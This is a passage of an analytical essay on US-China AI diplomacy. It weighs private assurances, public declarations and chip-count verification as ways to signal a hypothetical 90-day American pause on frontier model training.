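It is also one-sided, because Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only Xi's general remark about human control. Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then described it as covering major military operations. A defensive system that shot down a missile without human approval would break the first version but perhaps not the second. China and the United States could each keep the promise as it understood it and still accuse the other of a breach. Israel and the United States had a similar disagreement about what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons.

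In September the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's English account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen still used "artificial intelligence." The difference is small and may come from translation, but it gives some reason for caution, because one government's description of a shared understanding may not appear in the other's.

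### What an American analyst could make of Xi

Xi said in Washington in September, and again in Shenzhen in November, that AI must stay under human control. He had also called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. An American analyst could take this consistency as a sign that he meant it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that Xi made the point to Trump in their meeting as well as in public. But Xinhua writes for the public, so its account shows what China wanted others to think Xi had said in the meeting.

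China's private position might differ from its public one. When Trump wrote that China also wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, he may have been repeating what Chinese officials had told him. If so, Xi's public statements would be meant mainly for other countries. Roytburg notes that they let Beijing present itself as the responsible power, and that in July China launched an international AI organization with 29 countries, including no major Western democracies. However, Trump had his own reason to claim that China agreed with him, because the claim made his refusal of new limits look less unusual.

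Chinese officials might also disagree among themselves. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side in Geneva, and the agencies that usually negotiate technical AI questions had supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that China saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilize relations with the United States. Two years later, He Lifeng discussed AI alongside tariffs. An American analyst could reasonably wonder whether these officials can speak for the people who oversee China's AI companies and military programs. But governments everywhere divide up such work, so this is weak evidence of a dispute.

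Whichever explanation is right, Xi's statement should hardly change an American estimate of whether China will hold back. In May, Bessent described China as substantially behind, and a government that is behind has an obvious reason to urge caution on the country ahead. The phrase "under human control" also rules out very little, since China could train a much more capable model next month and say, perhaps sincerely, that humans controlled it.

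### What outsiders cannot see

The two governments had scheduled a session of the dialogue for November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's interview afterward mentions it, so it is unclear whether the session took place on time. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

It is also unclear how He Lifeng answered the American proposal in New York, which incidents would require a warning, and whether either government has sent one.

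The more important uncertainty is whether any of the leaders made a private promise, such as to delay a model or keep AI out of a particular weapon. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their officials met in between. After the three-way meeting in Shenzhen, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the leaders had exchanged their strategic intentions in person, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Their joint declaration is short and almost certainly leaves out some of what they told each other.

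The public record cannot settle whether the United States or China has privately given the other an assurance about AI, because an assurance that both sides kept secret would not appear in it. In early 1963, for example, an outsider would have found no American promise to remove the missiles from Turkey, although Robert Kennedy had made one the previous October.

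## Which channel would better convey restraint in AI, and what would each cost?

Suppose that on 1 March the American government decides that no American company should start training a model much stronger than today's best until 30 May, 90 days later. It wants China to know and believe this. An envoy could tell Beijing in confidence, the president could announce it on television, or the two governments could settle the details privately before the president announced the delay.

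Neither government has disclosed such a pledge, but a company has done something similar. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) reported that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well it follows people's intentions and values) and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

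Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. That would restrict how a company uses a finished model, while the pledge in this example restricts when training starts.

### How much would 90 days give up?

A government that plans to race can easily keep a promise that requires almost no sacrifice, so how well a delay signals restraint depends on how much the government gives up by delaying.

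Lotz quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a much smaller effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model suggests that putting off one training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If the effect grew in proportion, putting off the run by 90 days would delay those capabilities by about four to six days.

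A six-week delay might lose Anthropic its place ahead of an American competitor, even though its researchers would keep finding better methods and make up most of the lost time later. If every American company waited together, they would lose ground only to companies abroad, so a national delay could hurt each company less than delaying alone.

The United States would give up more by promising a waiting period for finished models. In Lifland's forecast, a wait of 60 to 90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. China would also find it very hard to tell whether researchers inside an American company were using a finished model too early. It has a better chance of noticing that tens of thousands of chips have started a training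 run.

### The envoy tells Beijing

Patell and Guest would class the envoy's promise as cheap talk. But private companies train America's strongest models, so a government that meant to keep the promise would have to get several companies to wait. Amodei wants Congress to give the government power to block dangerous training runs, which suggests that a president might now have to rely largely on persuasion. Companies that waited would have to reassign chips and staff, while a government that was lying could leave them alone.

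Accidental leaks would therefore be a bigger problem for the honest government. In an invented example, each person who knows about the pledge has a one-in-500 chance of telling a journalist within the 90 days. If the pledge is honest and 300 people in the government and the companies know about it, there is a 45% chance that at least one will talk. If the pledge is false and only 12 officials know, the chance is about 2%. Yarhi-Milo's theory works best when exposure threatens liars more than honest leaders, but these leaks threaten honest leaders more.

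China might also discover a breach too late to respond. A company that knew nothing of the pledge might start a training run in April and release the model in the autumn. By the time China worked out that training had begun too early, the pledge might have been expired for months.

An honest government's difficulty in keeping its restraint secret can help make its private promise credible. If Chinese intelligence saw several competing companies postpone training in the same week, it would have evidence that the government had acted on its envoy's promise. A single postponement would be weaker evidence, since Anthropic delayed its own run without any known request from the government.

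But China may find it harder to learn what these companies are doing. Anthropic delayed training partly to make its weights harder to steal, and the same security could hide its training schedule from a foreign government trying to check a promise. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns of this tension between transparency and security.

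Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its investors also have an interest in its plans. American law doesn't generally require a listed company to announce important news immediately, but a rule called Item 303 requires it to describe in its regular reports any known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. A 90-day delay would probably overlap with a quarterly report.

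In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court limited what investors can do about omissions by holding that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), a central rule against securities fraud. But a company that speaks must not leave out facts that would make its statement misleading, as the legal website JD Supra explains. A company could therefore say nothing about its next model without breaking that rule, but it could not tell investors that the model was on schedule when it was not. The Securities and Exchange Commission could still enforce Item 303.

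National security only partly excuses companies from disclosing a private pledge to investors. The Securities Exchange Act exempts people who cooperate with a federal agency on national security matters, but only from rules on record-keeping and accounting controls. A separate securities rule keeps classified information out of public filings. If the government classified the pledge, a company could leave it out of its reports, but its executives would still have to avoid misleading investors about the model.

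Investors might well think a delay is important. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after its announcement. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company doesn't show that investors liked the delay, especially since Amodei published many other proposals at the same time.

Exposure of a private assurance might not turn most Americans against the president. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, around the time of Trump and Xi's summit in Washington. In the poll, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), while 8% said it was developing too slowly.

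The poll had no question about promising China a delay, and someone who wants slower development may still dislike a secret deal with Beijing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of adults considered competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy. Myrick's experiments also suggest that Americans dislike secrecy in itself.

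The angriest people would probably be those who care most about staying ahead of China, including some legislators, officials and investors. Company leaders might be divided. Several have called for a slowdown, but Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A company can hold both views if it chooses its own delay, but it might object to a delay that the president has promised to Beijing.

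Exposure of a secret pledge to delay AI would hurt Trump more than a president who had publicly favored a delay. Ortutay and Sanders report that he opposed slowing AI because China might gain an advantage, so the pledge would contradict his argument. China would have some leverage over him, but because the delay itself might be popular, that leverage would come mainly from the secrecy, the contradiction and a determined minority of opponents.

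### The president announces it

If the president announces the same 90 days publicly, Beijing hears the same promise, but many more people can recognize a breach. Suppose a government that plans to race needs 300 people for a secret training run, and each again has a one-in-500 chance of telling a journalist. Because the pledge is public, all 300 know that the run breaks it.

| | Honest government | Government that plans to race |
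|---|---|---|
| Private assurance: chance that someone reveals the pledge | 45% | 2% |
| Public declaration: chance that someone reveals a breach | None | 45% |

The numbers are invented, and a government could lower the last one by letting fewer people work on the run or by threatening them with prosecution. But the comparison doesn't depend on the exact numbers. When companies do the work, a government that intends to honor a private promise will struggle to keep it secret, while a public promise is hard to break even if the government made it insincerely.

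The AP-NORC poll also bears on whether voters would punish a breach. Snyder and Borghard found audience costs mainly where the public already favored the promised policy, and most Americans think AI is moving too fast. That opinion could lead voters to punish leaders more for breaking a public pledge, though it also makes a secret pledge less dangerous to reveal.

There is good reason to doubt the penalty would be large. Patell and Guest question whether American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States. Levy and colleagues' experiment and its replication produced conflicting results on whether voters punish broken promises of restraint at all. Other governments could withhold future cooperation, but that would matter less if AI made the United States so powerful that it no longer needed them.

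China would also listen to what American AI companies say. When Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, they treated a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited by Patell and Guest. An American company that mocked the pledge or kept advertising an April training run could therefore make Beijing doubt the president. CSET argues that matching statements from government and company leaders can make a commitment more credible. It adds that officials may misinterpret signals about a technology they don't understand well. For example, a Chinese official who assumed that 90 days without a training run meant 90 days without progress would overestimate what America had given up.

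An announcement can also alarm the rival it is meant to reassure. Patell and Guest worry that restrictions on AI-derived weapons might suggest such weapons are close. If the president suddenly banned new training runs for 90 days, Chinese analysts would reasonably ask what the companies had found, and some might recommend speeding up China's own AI development.

Opponents of a slowdown would say that the president was handing the race to China, and others would say that 90 days was far too short. Anthropic recently drew the second kind of criticism when it promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model in research on more capable models for the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 kilometers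 an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and he compared Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

Both sides would also look for gaps in the wording. "Much stronger" could mean a larger training run, better test results or a new ability. The president could avoid some arguments by specifying an amount of computing power, but companies might then improve their models by other means. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities," which is also open to dispute.

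### Details first, then an announcement

In the third version, the envoy goes to Beijing about two weeks before the president speaks. The governments agree on how much computing counts as a large training run, which companies the pledge covers and what would happen if China released a much stronger model in the meantime. The president then announces the date and the main limit.

Beijing would learn more from a precise private assurance than from a speech, because it would know exactly what to look for. It could also compare the assurance with what the president said in public. If the envoy promised that no company would start a large training run but the president said only that companies would "act responsibly," Chinese leaders would have reason to think the private promise lacked support at home. If the promises were lies, Beijing could check the private one, and company staff could compare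 the public one with their own work.

While its assurance is still private, the United States also has a chance to ask for something in return, such as a Chinese delay of the same length, with both governments announcing their delays on the same day.

Keeping the plan secret for two weeks is much easier than for 90 days. The companies could prepare to pause while telling only a few executives, and the announcement might come before the next quarterly report. If the plan leaked, the president could give the speech early. But sharing a secret is informative because it is risky, and a short private stage creates little risk, so most of the extra credibility would have to come from the detail and the announcement.

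The private and public versions could also differ, as Nixon's did on Taiwan. An American company would follow the public wording, so any limit the president made only in private would still need an order or agreement to bind the company.

### The costs compared

The table covers a pledge by the American government. The last column shows what would change if the government settled the details privately and then made an announcement.

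| Channel | Cost | What it would mean for a 90-day pledge | With private details first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Exposure | Anger about secrecy and a promise to China, more than about slower AI | Mostly limited to the two weeks before the speech |
| Private | Excluded allies | Countries that restrict chip sales to China at America's request might feel deceived | Lower if allies hear before the speech |
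| Private | Officials who don't know of the promise | An official could approve or pay for a run that breaks it | Low for the announced terms |
| Private | A promise that lapses with its maker | Small over 90 days, larger if the pledge renews each quarter | Successors at least know of the public part |
| Public | Lost flexibility | Hard to resume early if China moves ahead | Lower if the public wording mentions such an exception |
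| Public | Lost bargaining leverage | China gets the delay without giving anything | Lower if talks come first |
| Public | Attack at home for conceding the race | Likely from legislators and investors who put competition first | Lower if China announces a delay too |
| Public | Vague wording | Each government and company reads "much stronger" differently | Lower between the governments, though companies may still disagree |

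The importance of flexibility depends on the length of America's lead. If the lead is six months and American progress stops completely for 90 days while China keeps improving, America would lose half of it. On Lifland's figures the loss would be much smaller, because American research would continue. A president who doesn't know which estimate is right may want an exception in case China moves ahead. But if the exception is broad, a government that planned to race all along can more easily find an excuse.

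Allies might be a bigger problem than these 90 days suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeats his support for American coordination with China on AI safety while keeping export controls in place. Controls work best when other countries that make chips or chipmaking machines apply them too. Those countries' governments might wonder why their companies should keep losing Chinese customers if Washington was making private promises to Beijing.

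### What writers on AI signaling recommend

CSET sorts costly signals into four kinds and gives AI examples of each. Two kinds come from Fearon's work: tying hands, such as by publicly committing to test models, and sinking costs, such as in testing facilities. Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, as with the expense of keeping monitoring equipment running in data centers. CSET's examples of these include tools that account for the chips in data centers. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the sender can partly recover them by behaving as promised. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can understand better.

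The last two kinds come from the political scientist Kai Quek. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) reports experiments in which all four kinds made a sender more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. A government willing to risk only a little on its pledge might therefore do best with a reducible cost, something like a deposit.

CSET doesn't pick a single best channel. It advises governments to consider how to reveal something as well as whether to reveal it, and to make signals part of a coherent strategy. It also recommends testing signals in exercises and in talks with allies and competitors. This would help with the 90-day pledge, since an exercise might show, before either side had promised anything, that Chinese and American officials understood "much stronger" differently.

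Patell and Guest consider a harder promise, that America would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They see diplomacy mainly as a supplement to costlier measures. Regular talks can renew old assurances and show whether a rival believes them, but Patell and Guest also recommend several other measures, such as closer congressional oversight of the use of force and leaders with a record of restraint.

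Their most direct use of reducible costs is escrow, where a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose by breaking its word. For example, the United States might place AI chips in another country and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them after a breach. One difficulty is deciding when to return the property, since a patient aggressor could wait until then to break its promise. A 90-day pledge makes this easier because the promise itself has an end date.

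The deposit has to be large if cheating is hard to detect. Suppose starting early is worth 10 to a government and China has a 30% chance of finding out. The deposit would have to exceed about 33 (10 / 0.3) to make cheating unattractive. With an 80% chance of discovery, anything above 12.5 would be enough.

The most recent proposals differ on whether a pause should come before negotiations. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants laws that slow it down, with some coordination with China. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China alone would allow. He therefore recommends pausing research on better AI as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China," and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless,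 he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland's pause would give China better evidence of restraint than the 90-day pledge because it would stop the research that lets companies make up lost time. The United States would also lose more under the pause if China didn't respond. As signals, both plans lack much the same thing, a way for China to see what American companies are doing.

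### Checking the chips

To check the 90-day pledge, China would have to confirm that no company was starting a large run in the data centers China knew about, and that there were no hidden ones. Patell and Guest divide the problem of checking their promise about powerful AI in a similar way. They think the methods for checking are still at an early stage, and that American companies' need to protect their technical secrets would make it harder.

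Even an incomplete count of chips could be useful for a pledge this short. Suppose a planned run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days. If inspectors can account for all but 10,000 suitable chips, a secret run on those 10,000 would take 900 days. During the 90-day pledge, the company would gain a head start equal to nine days of the planned run. If 100,000 chips were missing, it could finish the run in secret during the pledge.

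This works only if inspectors know what the counted chips are doing. Companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer customers' questions, so a company could describe training as customer service. Inspectors would need records of the work or equipment that measured it. The example also assumes that training methods stay the same. If a company found a way to train the model with a tenth of the computing, 10,000 missing chips would be enough to train it.

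Researchers have proposed hardware that could enforce limits on how chips work together, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one such design might need several years of development. That is too late for a pledge that starts in March. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators could notice a forbidden training run, but because an American company gave them access, China would have little reason to trust them unless China had helped to choose them.

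Checks could support either kind of promise. Under a private assurance, a company might show Chinese inspectors records that it would never publish. However, if those inspectors visited a data center, its staff would soon realize that the two governments had an agreement. After a public declaration, outside monitors could also look for breaches, although they would usually have less access to the companies' records. The third route could combine both approaches by showing inspectors technical records and declaring a limit publicly.

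### What would words add to acts?

Perhaps China should disregard what an envoy or the president says and watch how American companies use their chips. In the Berlin Crisis, Soviet actions affected American judgments more than private or public statements did. If American companies visibly kept enough chips away from training for 90 days, Beijing would have better evidence than any promise. If Beijing couldn't see how the chips were used, an American government that valued a short lead highly enough would have good reason to lie through either channel.

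But chips can be idle because a company lacks electricity, is repairing a building or has a technical problem. If the United States has promised to keep them out of training until 30 May, a large run on 10 April would break that promise, so China would learn more from the run than if no promise had been made. The promise also lets China decide during the 90 days whether to delay its own training, instead of discovering afterward that the United States had waited.

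A private assurance makes the most sense when the president cannot announce a delay. A president who has publicly opposed slowing AI may refuse to promise a delay on television but agree to one in a closed meeting. The case for a private assurance is also stronger if the Chinese government would accept a joint pause only without publicity. But the companies would still have to carry out the promise for it to persuade Beijing, and the longer they did so, the more likely someone would be to reveal it.

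A public declaration looks better if the president is free to make one. So many company employees would have to know about an American delay that the government could not reliably keep it secret, and if the promise were public, those employees could reveal that the government was breaking it. Settling the details privately first would keep much of that advantage while reducing the chance of a misunderstanding or a public refusal. It would also leave the United States some bargaining leverage until the announcement.

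The choice matters less if China makes the pledge. A Chinese engineer who knew that a secret training run had broken a public promise would have fewer safe ways to tell anyone, and Washington would find it harder to judge whether a leader faced serious opposition at home. A public declaration would still commit the Chinese government in front of other countries, but it would add fewer people who could report a violation, so the United States would have to rely more on counting chips. American export licenses provide part of that count, though they don't cover smuggled chips or chips made by Chinese companies.
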